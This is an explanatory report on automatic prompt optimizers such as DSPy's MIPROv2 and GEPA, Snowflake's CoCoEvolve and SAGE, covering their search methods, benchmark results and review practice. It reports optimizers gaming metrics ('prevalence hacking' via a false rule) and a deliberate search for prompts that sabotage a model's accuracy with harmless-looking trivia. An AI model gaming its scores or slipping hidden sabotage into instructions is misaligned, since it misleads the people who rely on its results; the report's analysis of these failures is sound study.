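# Optimizer-written prompts in production: how they are made, checked and released

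## What an optimizer-written prompt is

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it answers. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question is the prompt, and that person reads and judges the answer. In a commercial product, the prompt is part of the software. It states the task, the rules and the format of the answer, and sometimes includes a few worked examples. The program sends it to the model with every customer's message, and nobody reads most of the replies.

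People have mostly written prompts by hand, through trial and error. A prompt optimizer is a search program that proposes variants of the wording or the examples, runs each variant on sample cases, scores the results and keeps the variant with the best score. DSPy, an open-source Python framework that began at Stanford, is widely used for this. People often adopt it to make prompts easier to maintain. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes how manual tuning of one prompt soon stopped improving it, and how every change of model, and even a small edit, risked breaking cases that had worked before.

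### The parts of a search

Suppose a software company wants a language model to mark each incoming support ticket P1, P2 or P3, from most to least severe. This model is called the task model. To search for a better prompt, the company needs a way to grade the model's answers and a set of tickets to grade them on.

The metric is the function that scores an output. For tickets, it can give one point if the model's label matches an experienced support engineer's label and zero otherwise. Longer answers can rarely be compared this directly, so some teams have another language model, called a judge, score them using its own prompt.

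The graded tickets are split into a development set, which the optimizer may use, and a test set, which is kept away from it. The development set contains training items, on which the optimizer tries out prompts and collects feedback, and validation items, whose scores decide between variants. (DSPy's documentation uses "development set" only for the examples a developer explores with before optimizing anything.) The company uses the test set only to measure the prompt that the search has chosen. According to DSPy's guidance, 30 examples often bring substantial value, but teams should aim for at least 300. It also suggests using 20% of them for training and 80% for validation, the reverse of the usual split for neural networks. This is presumably because a model can infer a rule from a few failures, while determining which of two similar prompts is better takes many more cases.

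A candidate is a prompt variant under test. The incumbent is the prompt now in production, and a candidate has to beat it to be worth releasing. At Dropbox, engineers tested each new prompt for a chat agent against the existing production prompt on the same examples (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*). The optimizer starts from a seed prompt, which may be the incumbent or a one-line description of the task.

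Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the paper that introduced one of DSPy's main optimizers, state the problem formally. Write *x* for an input and *m* for whatever the grader needs to know about it, such as the right label, a rubric or a set of unit tests. Φ(*x*; π) is the output of the system under prompt π, and the metric μ returns a number between 0 and 1. With the model's weights fixed, the optimizer looks for

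$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),\,m)\,\big]$$

within a budget of at most *B* scored runs. The expectation runs over 𝒯, the whole population of cases that the system might meet, and nobody can compute it. The optimizer works with an average over the validation items instead, and that average can flatter a prompt whose wording happens to suit those items. The test set exists to expose the difference. It cannot expose a fault in μ itself, because the same metric scores the test set too.

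### What a person declares and what the optimizer fills in

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between the developer and the framework. The developer writes a signature, which declares the inputs and outputs. `question -> answer` is a complete signature. So is `english_document -> french_translation`, and the framework derives an instruction to translate from its field names. As DSPy's *Signatures* explains, the developer specifies what the model needs to do and leaves open how to ask for it. A ticket-routing example on DSPy's home page consists of one short English sentence, one input (the ticket) and two outputs (an urgency of low or high, and a team name). The developer also picks a module, which is a strategy for calling the model, such as having it reason in writing before it answers, and then supplies examples and a metric.

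According to Khattab and colleagues, the optimizer can adjust the choice of model, the instructions and field labels, and the demonstrations in each call. Demonstrations are worked examples placed in the prompt for the task model to imitate. Their 2023 work concentrated on demonstrations and typically needed correct answers only for a program's final output, not for the steps in between.

DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* describes the loop GEPA uses to improve a prompt's instructions. The optimizer first runs the program on training examples with the task model and scores each result. It then sends the examples and their scores to a proposer model, a language model that writes new instructions. Finally, it runs the program with the new instructions, scores the results, and keeps the best candidates. The loop repeats until the budget runs out. The metric can attach a sentence of explanation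 to each score, so the proposer can use the reason for a failure as well as the score. DSPy's guide recommends a larger model as proposer when the task model is small, since the search calls the proposer only a few times.

Khattab and colleagues call this step compiling, and they liken handcrafted prompts to classifier weights set by hand. As with a compiler, a developer can change the declaration and run the optimizer again without ever looking at the wording. The analogy is weaker in that a conventional compiler translates source code by fixed rules, whereas the text of an optimized prompt depends on the examples, the metric, both models and a good deal of random sampling.

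Developers who use an optimizer still have work to do, but the effort they once spent on phrasing goes into deciding what counts as a good answer. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, observes that the optimizer cannot start until a team has supplied examples and a metric, and that teams working by hand often have neither.

### Hand-written prompts, optimized prompts and agents' own edits

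Dingler gives an example of a hand-written prompt: "Summarize this support ticket. Be concise. Don't apologize." Someone types it, reads a summary and adjusts the wording. The prompt still counts as hand-written here if that person asks a chatbot to polish it, because a person picked the text after looking at a few outputs. Dingler notes that a carefully managed production prompt could contain the same words. The two differ in the procedure around the text, so nobody can reliably identify an optimized prompt by reading it.

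DSPy's guide to GEPA includes a short example of an optimized prompt. The seed prompt was a single sentence asking for a classical haiku from the given inputs. The optimized prompt requires exactly three lines of five, seven and five syllables, ranks the criteria for success, forbids the first person, and tells the model to suggest the season without naming it. The optimizer, not a person, added these instructions, and it kept them because outputs under the new prompt scored 90.1% on the metric, up from 78.1%. The metric counted lines and syllables and penalized first-person pronouns and repeated input words, and the optimized prompt has rules on each of these.

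An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Some agents can edit the files that hold their own instructions. For example, a coding agent's tests might fail because a database is not running. After starting the database and passing the tests, the agent might add a line to its instruction file telling itself to start the database first next time. This edit is based on one experience and takes effect immediately, without being scored on a set of examples or compared with the previous version. If an agent's instructions do go through an optimizer, they are optimized prompts like any others.

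### From seed prompt to finished text

Dingler reports a small run in which the task was to assign a severity to support tickets. The development set had eight tickets, and the metric was exact agreement with a human-written severity rubric. The openly available gpt-oss-120b was both the task model and the proposer model. The seed prompt specified only the form of the output and got six of the eight tickets right. After fourteen calls to the metric, the proposer model inferred definitions of the severity levels P1, P2 and P3 from the traces of the failed cases (records of input, reasoning and output) and added them to the instruction. That candidate got seven right. The loop rejected a later variant that got only six right, and the seven-ticket prompt was still the best when the budget ran out.

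The gain is one ticket, on a set that the proposer model had used when it wrote the rules, so the score is little evidence of how the prompt would perform on new tickets. The optimizer used labelled cases to reconstruct a rubric that already existed and that a person could have pasted into the seed prompt. Every candidate misclassified one ticket, which lay on the boundary between P2 and P3. On Dingler's reading, only a better rubric or more examples would have helped there.

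The winning text was also defective. The proposer model had mixed its own reasoning into the instruction, and the text broke off in the middle of a guideline. Both faults went into every later run. The loop checked each candidate's score but never whether the candidate was a well-formed instruction.

Dingler describes these prompts without printing them. DSPy's *Tutorial* on a similar task shows the wording before and after optimization. Its program sorts messages to a facilities company by urgency, sentiment and topic. The data are 200 messages, split into 66 for training, 66 for validation and 68 for the test. The seed instruction for urgency was "Read the provided message and determine the urgency." GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, was the task model, and the much larger GPT-5 wrote the candidate instructions.

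The first rewrite of the urgency instruction was a long rubric with factors to weigh and examples to follow. It scored the same as the seed on a sample of three messages, and the optimizer discarded it. Over 39 rounds, which took under an hour, 21 candidates did well enough to join the pool. The winner descended from the seed through four intermediate versions. Its urgency instruction is more than 300 words long and includes triggers for a high rating, such as a gas leak or a security breach, a warning against reading urgency into polite phrases, and rules for doubtful cases. On the test set, the average score across the three sorting tasks rose from 75.4% to 87.0%.

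This is better evidence than the eight-ticket run, since the optimizer had no access to the 68 test messages. But those messages come from the same collection as the development set, and the result comes from one run on one task.

One of the closing rules is "If unclear and no risk/time pressure is indicated, default to low." This is a sensible way to raise the score on these data, but it is also a policy on how a company treats customers who express themselves badly. Nobody at a company chose that policy, and the developer had declared only that urgency must be low, medium or high.

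Both runs were demonstrations. To put an optimizer-written prompt into service, a developer saves the optimized program to a file, which stores the new instructions as ordinary text, and the application loads that file in place of the current one. Companies can add steps between saving and loading the file. Jumani and Meyerzon report that Dropbox runs automated checks on each candidate's structure, completeness and size. A completeness check might well have stopped the truncated instruction in Dingler's run.

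### History and present use

Automatic prompt search is nearly as old as the commercial use of hand-written prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, which had a language model propose a pool of instructions and selected among them by score. The selected instructions matched or beat those from human annotators on all 24 simple induction tasks. In 2023, other groups tried evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, generally on one model call at a time. In October of that year, Khattab and colleagues published DSPy, which extended the search to programs that chain several calls. MIPROv2, which tunes instructions and demonstrations together, followed in June 2024. GEPA came in July 2025 and added the ability to read traces and written feedback. Agrawal and colleagues report that it outperformed MIPROv2 on every benchmark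 and model they tried.

DSPy's deployment page lists Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox, JetBlue, Moody's, Replit, AWS, Sephora, VMware and "dozens more" as running the framework in production. A longer list from DSPy has about thirty entries, with a line on each. Shopify extracts structured data from all the shops on its platform, AWS moves prompts from larger models to smaller ones, and JetBlue has several chatbots. Nous Research, an AI company, applies GEPA to the skills, prompts and code of its Hermes agent.

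The list shows which companies use the framework, but not whether they all ship optimized prompts. It consists of companies that have spoken publicly or given permission, and the page invites readers to submit their own entries. Many entries don't mention optimization, and Sephora's states only that the uses are undisclosed. The savings figures also call for caution. According to the list, Shopify cut yearly costs by a factor of about 550, while DSPy's guide to GEPA, which links to the same talk, describes the solution as about 75 times cheaper. The two figures may measure different things, but neither page explains the gap.

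Accounts by a company's own engineers are more informative. In Jumani and Meyerzon's account, GEPA proposed changes to a live chat agent's system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for all its conversations, and a launch followed. They required most edits to be small, targeted updates to the existing instructions, so the optimizer had less freedom than in the tutorial, where it expanded one sentence into a page.

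## How prompt optimizers search and what they may change

Every optimizer's design limits what it can change, apart from any limits that a team sets, as Dropbox did. The earliest optimizers could replace only a single instruction. Later ones can add worked examples or rewrite the prompts of several linked steps, and some of the newest can change the program code around the model. A team needs to know these limits before it plans a review, because reviewers may have to check code, such as a new database query, rather than a few new sentences.

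### From one instruction to a whole program

The simplest optimizers, such as Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2022) and OPRO (2023), change only the instruction text. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) describes how OPRO gives the proposer model a list of earlier instructions with their scores. The list doesn't explain why some instructions scored higher than others. The proposer writes a new instruction, and OPRO adds it to the list with its score.

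In ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2025), a language model reads the failed outputs and writes a critique explaining the failures, and the optimizer revises the prompt to address it. Researchers call this critique a "textual gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) notes that the model writing the critique is typically stronger than the task model.

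Programs that chain several model calls are harder to optimize. A program might write a search query, read the results and then answer, while the metric scores only the answer. When the answer is wrong, the optimizer has to identify which step caused the error. MIPROv2 chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations for each step. GEPA rewrites each step's instruction in full and does not select demonstrations separately.

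In the most recent designs, a coding agent acts as the proposer. SAGE, from the mental-health company Slingshot AI, uses agents that write and run analysis code, but their output is still an ordinary system prompt. CoCoEvolve, from the data-platform company Snowflake, can edit any text, including prompts, settings and SQL code. In February 2026, Agrawal and colleagues announced `optimize_anything`, which similarly extends GEPA from prompts to text in general.

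### MIPROv2: choosing from a fixed menu

MIPROv2 separates writing from choosing. Suppose a support program has two steps, one that labels a ticket and one that drafts a reply. The optimizer first builds a menu of options for each step and then looks for the combination that scores best. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues set out the underlying algorithm, MIPRO, in this order:

1. **Collect demonstrations.** The optimizer runs training inputs through the program and keeps the runs whose final output scores above a threshold. From these it assembles several alternative sets of worked examples for each step.
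2. **Propose instructions.** The proposer model receives a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and some of the collected demonstrations, and writes several instructions for each step.
3. **Try a combination.** The optimizer picks one instruction and one demonstration set per step, then scores the resulting program on a small random sample of training items, called a mini-batch.
4. **Update the surrogate.** The surrogate is a cheap statistical model that estimates, from the trials so far, which combinations are likely to score well. It guides the next pick.
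5. **Confirm the leaders.** At regular intervals the optimizer takes the combination with the best mini-batch average and scores it on the full set. When the trials run out, it returns the best of these fully scored combinations.

Step 5 is necessary because a mediocre combination can score highest on a small sample by luck. Scoring every combination in full would take too many runs. At the "heavy" setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets. If each step has that many options, a one-step program has 324 combinations and a two-step program has 104,976. Their searches used between 2,270 and 6,926 runs of the program, depending on the task.

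The surrogate in MIPRO is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how common each option is in each group. It then favours combinations *v* with a high ratio ℓ(*v*)/*g*(*v*), where ℓ(*v*) is the combination's estimated frequency among the better trials and *g*(*v*) is its estimated frequency among the worse ones. An instruction that appears more often in the better trials than in the worse ones will therefore be tried more, with different demonstrations.

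The drawback of this design is that the set of instructions stays fixed. If none of the 18 instructions mentions a rule the task depends on, no later trial can add it, even when the failures clearly show that it is missing.

In their 2024 experiments, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that tuning only the demonstrations usually worked better than tuning only the instructions. They tested seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as the task model and mostly GPT-3.5 as the proposer. Tuning both together gave the best result on five of the seven tasks. On a heart-disease classification task, tuning the demonstrations raised test accuracy from 26.8% to 79.2%, while tuning the instructions gave 25.8%.

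New instructions helped more than demonstrations on a question-answering task in which the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. Instructions raised the score from 6% to 14.6%, demonstrations raised it to 10.4%, and the two together raised it to 23.3%. An instruction can state a conditional rule in full, which a few examples cannot do. However, the seed prompt already contained the rules, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues caution that their optimizers had little ability to infer such rules unaided.

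Small faults in a seed can also persist. In a flower-classification task, the seed contained the typo "versicolour" where the data had "versicolor". MIPRO reached 68.7% from this seed and 88.6% from the corrected one.

### GEPA: rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

GEPA goes on writing new instructions throughout the search. The previous section outlined its loop. In full, Agrawal and colleagues specify it as follows:

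1. Score the seed program on every validation item and place it in a pool of candidates.
2. Select one candidate from the pool by the Pareto rule explained below, and select one step of its program, taking the steps in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a mini-batch of training items (three in the published experiments). Save the traces, the scores and any text the evaluator produces.
4. Give all this to the proposer model with the step's current instruction, and ask for a new instruction.
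5. Run the changed program on the same mini-batch. Discard it if its average score has not risen.
6. Otherwise, score it on every validation item and add it to the pool.

The optimizer repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has used up its budget, then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation items.

The evaluator's text in step 3 can be a compiler's error message for generated code, or a list of the documents that a search program has not yet found. It can also be a human grader's written comment.

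GEPA's prompts grow so long because of the standing request to the proposer model. It includes the line "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", and it instructs the proposer to put that information into the instruction because the task model may not have it later. One published prompt is for a program that answers questions from Wikipedia in two searches. The seed prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. The optimized prompt states that the first search often covers just one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for linked documents still missing. It also contains a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The program now sends that query, which presumably came from a training question, to the model with every request.

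#### The Pareto rule

An optimizer that always revises its best candidate can get stuck, using the rest of its budget on small variations that don't improve it. GEPA instead keeps any candidate that does best on at least one validation item, unless another candidate makes it redundant. The retained candidates form the Pareto front.

Let *S*ₖ[*i*] be the score of candidate *k* on item *i*. For each item, the optimizer finds the highest score in the pool and lists the candidates that achieve it. It then removes every candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on all items and better on at least one. If *f*(*k*) is the number of items on which a surviving candidate *k* has the top score, the optimizer selects it for revision with probability

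$$P(k)=\frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)}$$

Suppose the ticket company has three candidates and four validation tickets, with one point for a correct label:

| Candidate | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A and C share the top score on tickets 1 and 2, B alone is right on ticket 3, and A alone is right on ticket 4. C drops out because A beats it on ticket 4 and matches it on the others. That leaves A with three top scores and B with one.

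A greedy optimizer would revise A every time. One that kept the two best averages would keep A and C and discard B, the only candidate whose instruction handles ticket 3. The Pareto rule keeps B despite its poor average, so a later revision might combine that instruction with better general rules. If the search stopped here, the optimizer would still return A.

Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four tasks, with the rest of the search unchanged. Always revising the best candidate, as TextGrad does, added 6.1 points to the seed's average score. Keeping the four best candidates, like ProTeGi, added 5.1 points, and the Pareto rule added 12.4.

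An optional operation called Merge combines two candidates that have improved different steps of the same program. It helped with one task model and hurt with the other. In the worst case, it turned a small gain over the seed on an instruction-following test into a loss of more than eight points. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the loss to settings they did not adjust for each model.

### GEPA's benchmark results

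The February 2026 revision of *GEPA* covers six tasks and two task models, the small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. With Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues also ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, not its prompt. The table gives Qwen3 8B's test scores in per cent. A run is one execution of the program plus its scoring.

| Task | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's total runs |
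|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several Wikipedia articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (obeying exact output constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking personal data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
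| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by six points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, but GRPO won on AIME-2025. The claim that GEPA needs "up to 35x fewer" runs compares the 24,000 runs GRPO used on every task with the 678 GEPA had used when it found its best prompt on IFBench. The whole GEPA search on IFBench took 3,593 runs. GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidate prompts on the validation items. By the time each search found its best prompt, it had used only 79 to 737 training runs, which are the ones the proposer model learns from.

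A team with a small budget has good reason to find this attractive. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning with a large budget, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs.

In the abstract of the conference version, Agrawal and colleagues report an advantage over MIPROv2 of more than ten percentage points and cite 12 points on AIME-2025. Margins that large occur on individual tasks, but the average over all six is about seven points with either task model. The AIME-2025 test has 30 problems, each tried five times, so 12 points amounts to 18 of 150 answers. Part of that gap also exists because MIPROv2 made the program worse than its seed, which happened on three of the six tasks with Qwen3 8B. A search can evidently return a prompt that scored best on the development data but does worse than the original on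 new questions.

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7% and TextGrad to 59.1%. Agrawal and colleagues also took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average was 62.0%, still higher than MIPROv2 and TextGrad achieved when they searched with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA's searches and tests with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86, and MIPROv2's cost $76. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of demonstrations. Shorter prompts are cheaper to run because model providers charge for every input token.

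The same loop can make a prompt worse if the metric rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and asked for prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task or omitting anything needed to solve it. The winning prompt had trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins scattered among the original instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" where its answer should have gone. Someone reading the prompt would have had little reason to expect such a large drop, because the trivia looked silly but harmless.

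### Coding agents as proposers

GEPA's proposer model works from three examples at a time and cannot run anything, while a coding agent can count errors across a whole dataset, test a theory and try out a draft before submitting it. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extra analysis helps by comparing three strategies within the same search. In each of ten rounds, a strategy produced three candidates, and the optimizer replaced the current prompt only if one scored higher.

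The simplest strategy, SPO-RS, shows the proposer model the current best prompt and a summary of its errors, and asks for an improved version. A high sampling temperature, which makes the model's output more random, keeps the candidates varied. SPO-GA keeps two prompts and either combines them or revises one. SAGE divides the work among several agents. An analyst agent runs scripts over all the results and suggests eight explanations for the errors, and a coordinating agent picks five to investigate. Separate agents then check each of these against exact counts and traces, and others turn the best findings into complete new prompts.

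DeepSeek-V3.1 was the task model. The tests covered turning descriptions of financial formulas into code (Formula, 200 test items), classifying terms in financial text (FiNER, 441 items) and carrying out multi-step jobs in simulated apps (AppWorld, 168 items). Scores are percentages, and those for the three new strategies are averages of three runs.

| Method | Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
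| Unoptimized | 67.5 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.5 | 72.3 | – |
| GEPA | 71.5 | 73.5 | 64.9 |
| ACE (adds small edits after each example) | 85.0 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| SPO-RS | 85.5 | **77.5** | 78.0 |
| SPO-GA | 85.5 | 76.2 | **79.8** |
| SAGE | **86.5** | 76.5 | 79.2 |

Each of the three new strategies comes first on one task. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors each task produces. On Formula, they argue, one reasoning mistake leads to others, so tracing the root cause helps. AppWorld's errors are procedural and specific to each job, which favours simpler search. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results of three tasks, and the differences are tiny. SAGE leads by two questions out of 200 on Formula, and SPO-GA leads SAGE by one job on AppWorld.

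On these tests, an agent team with analysis tools did barely better than one well-informed request repeated with some randomness. All three strategies used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer model, so the comparison among them is fair. The larger gap to GEPA and MIPROv2 is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues say they kept the proposer the same only for their own strategies, so a stronger proposer could account for some of the difference. They think the agents' analysis is more useful when there are no correct answers to score against, and they have used SAGE without such answers on a live chatbot.

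#### CoCoEvolve

Snowflake's *Engineering Blog* (2026) introduced CoCoEvolve on 3 June. The optimizer selects a parent from an archive of earlier candidates, as GEPA does, and passes it to Snowflake's coding agent. The agent receives a short record of recent strategies and how each affected the score. It can also search the archive, for example to find which edit first solved a case and whether a later edit broke it. Before submitting a new version, the agent can run the draft on sample rows and fix any errors.

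All the performance figures for CoCoEvolve come from Snowflake, which sells the product built on it. Snowflake's *CoCoEvolve* reports that accuracy at removing personal information from text rose from 49.4% to 90.7%. In a later comparison by Snowflake, CoCoEvolve scored 79.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 68.3% for GEPA and 36.3% for the seed. On hard questions from the data-analysis benchmark DABStep, Snowflake reports that CoCoEvolve raised an agent's score from 21.6% to 92.8%, while GEPA reached 30.4%. CoCoEvolve also came first on all six of the company's tests with AI functions, which are database functions that call a language model.

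The design of some of these comparisons favours CoCoEvolve. One of its two largest leads was on a puzzle that Snowflake built to test the agent's ability to search its history, and scored on the same 50 examples used in the search. In another test, GEPA used up to 71% of its budget on SQL that would not compile. According to Snowflake, GEPA received only a zero for each compiler error, with no diagnostic. Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to use evaluator text such as compiler messages, so passing those messages to it might have avoided much of the waste. The HotpotQA figures look more reliable, since GEPA's 68.3% is close to the 69.0% that its own developers obtained with GPT-4.1 Mini.

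The puzzle also shows that an optimizer can produce code instead of a prompt. Each input was a six-digit string, and the correct count depended on twelve rules, eleven of which were missing from the seed. CoCoEvolve recovered all twelve and wrote them as a fixed SQL expression that runs without a language model. In general, Snowflake lets the optimizer turn a single model call into a pipeline of several calls with ordinary code between them, as long as the function's inputs and outputs keep the same form. In Snowflake's *Cortex AI Function Evaluation and Optimization*, the optimizer may also change the model. It leaves the original function untouched and records the candidates separately, so a team can compare them before switching. However, the reviewer has to check the code and the choice of model as well as the wording.

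### Textual gradients and the reasons for an edit

Optimizers that critique failures leave an explanation for each edit, which looks useful to a reviewer. How far the reviewer should trust it depends on whether the critique is what improves the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this question.

In neural-network training, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The chain rule of calculus carries that information back from the output to the weights. Let θ be the prompt, *ŷ* the output and ℒ the evaluation of the output. The textual version imitates

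$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

with a series of requests to a language model. The first asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. The second asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. The last asks for a prompt with those changes. No derivative is involved, and nothing guarantees that the new prompt will do better.

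If the critiques behaved like gradients, wrong labels should mislead the search, and long training on a few examples should cause overfitting. Melcer and colleagues tested both predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, which consists of puzzles about who is telling the truth. Deliberately wrong answers in the training data caused no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three. When every label was wrong, the optimizer failed to learn the wrong answers. In training on 30 examples, accuracy on those examples was about the same after a hundred steps as after the first ten steps. The chain of requests and a single request for a better prompt differed significantly in only one setting, on Web of Lies, where the chain did better.

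Their explanation is that the search mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit, and rarely picks up anything from a particular question. In line with this, asking the model to improve the prompt without any data raised scores on two of the three datasets.

This may not apply to every commercial task. In Dingler's ticket run, the labels reflected a company's own definitions of severity, which general advice could not supply, so wrong labels would probably do more damage there. The study also used only one model and one implementation, and its results varied considerably between trials.

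Zhu and colleagues summarize Melcer's study as attributing the gains from prompt optimization to exploration and validated selection, which means generating varied prompts and keeping those that score best on separate validation items. The study supports a narrower claim, because Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from validation in their main experiments. However, they ran only five validated trials per setting and would have missed moderate effects.

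In a follow-up on Web of Lies, choosing among five new variants at each step clearly beat accepting every rewrite, but checking a single variant against the current prompt did not. This suggests that validation helped there mainly by giving the search more chances to find a good prompt, and less by blocking bad ones. That fits the strong results of SPO-RS, which also relies on several varied attempts and a score.

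Melcer and colleagues then traced how one of the best Web of Lies prompts came about. They measured accuracy with each of its eight sections removed and with each section alone. The gain came from the third section, which told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never accept "unknown" too early.

That statement is false, since some of the puzzles don't give enough information to determine whether a character is truthful. The error began when the judge scoring the outputs marked an answer of "unknown" as wrong and labeled all three characters truthful, although one was indeterminate. The next critique generalized this mistake into a rule, which the optimizer added to the prompt. Accuracy rose anyway, because the task model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Melcer and colleagues use the term "prevalence hacking" for a prompt that improves accuracy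 on common answers by nearly forbidding the rare one. When the feedback contained the true answers, the optimizer usually wrote a milder and more accurate instruction, but the task model followed it less reliably.

A proposer model's stated reason for an edit is a guess based on a few failures. The optimizer tests whether the edit raises the score but not whether the reason is true, so it can keep an edit whose explanation is false. The resulting errors affect people with uncommon cases. On support tickets, a rule that billing problems are never P1 could raise the average score and still misclassify every urgent billing problem.

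Reviewers can check whether a passage matters by removing it and running the tests again, as Melcer and colleagues did, and whether it is true by comparing it with the labelled data. In the Web of Lies case, counting the puzzles with "unknown" in the answer would have been enough to check whether the passage was true.

### What each optimizer changes and produces

| Optimizer | What varies | Feedback used | What comes out |
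|---|---|---|---|
| APE | One instruction | Scores, for selection only | Text of one instruction |
| OPRO | One instruction | Earlier instructions and their scores | Text of one instruction |
| ProTeGi, TextGrad | One prompt | Written critiques of outputs | Text of one prompt |
| MIPROv2 | Instruction and demonstrations for each step | Mini-batch scores, used to choose from a fixed menu | Saved program file with instructions and demonstrations |
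| GEPA | Instruction for each step | Traces, scores and the evaluator's text | Saved program file with instructions |
| SAGE | One system prompt | Agents' analysis of errors across the dataset | Text of a complete system prompt |
| CoCoEvolve | Prompts, code, settings or agent specifications | Scores, search history and trial runs on the real system | New version of the edited item, such as the SQL body of a function |

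## Examples copied from a model's own runs

An optimizer that adds demonstrations to a prompt needs worked examples, but a company's labelled data usually contains only inputs and final answers, and writing out the steps in between takes an expert's time. BootstrapFewShot, which DSPy's *Optimizers* suggests as a safe first try, has a language model write the steps instead. It collects demonstrations from the program's successful runs, as MIPROv2 does for its menu. This saves a lot of labelling, but the prompt then contains text that nobody wrote as a demonstration and perhaps nobody has read.

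### From a training ticket to a demonstration

Suppose the ticket company's program has two steps. The first writes a search query for the company's help pages. The second takes the ticket and the retrieved pages, reasons in writing and assigns P1, P2 or P3. A support engineer has labelled the training tickets with their severity and nothing else. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, compiling this program works as follows:

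1. The optimizer sets up a teacher, which is the program that will produce the examples. By default, it is a copy of the company's own program, but the company can choose a stronger model. An uncompiled teacher first receives up to 16 labelled tickets to imitate.
2. The teacher processes a training ticket. If that ticket is among the teacher's own examples, the optimizer removes it first, so the teacher can't copy the label.
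3. The metric compares the teacher's severity with the engineer's. If a metric returns a number, the company can set a minimum score.
4. When a run passes, the optimizer copies each step's inputs and outputs from the trace. The first step gains a demonstration made up of the ticket and the query. The second gains the ticket, the retrieved pages, the reasoning and the label.
5. The optimizer stops once each step has enough demonstrations, four by default. It then adds plain labelled tickets, without queries or reasoning, up to a total of 16.

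Nobody has judged the queries or the reasoning. They become examples because the runs that contained them ended with the right label.

An accepted run can also change the form of the output. Khattab and colleagues tested a program for school mathematics problems that had a question field and an answer field but no field for reasoning. One demonstration in the prompt that the optimizer built for Llama 2 13B puts the full calculation of a shopping bill in the answer field, ending with $117. The metric accepted this because it checked only the final number. Writing out the calculation was useful, and with GPT-3.5, two rounds of bootstrapping raised this program's score on the development questions from 24.0% to 64.7%. But an application that expected only a number in that field would have failed.

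### Choosing a set and saving it

A single pass produces one set of demonstrations, and that set depends on the order of the training items. The random-search variant, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, therefore repeats the pass. With the default settings in DSPy's published source code, it generates 19 candidates. Sixteen use shuffled training data, with one to four bootstrapped demonstrations per step. The other three are baselines: no demonstrations, labelled examples only, and a set from the unshuffled data. The optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest validation score.

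If the developer supplies no validation set, the code uses the training set for validation too. A comment on that line reads "TODO: FIXME: Note this choice." The optimizer may therefore score a program on a question whose worked answer is already in the program's prompt.

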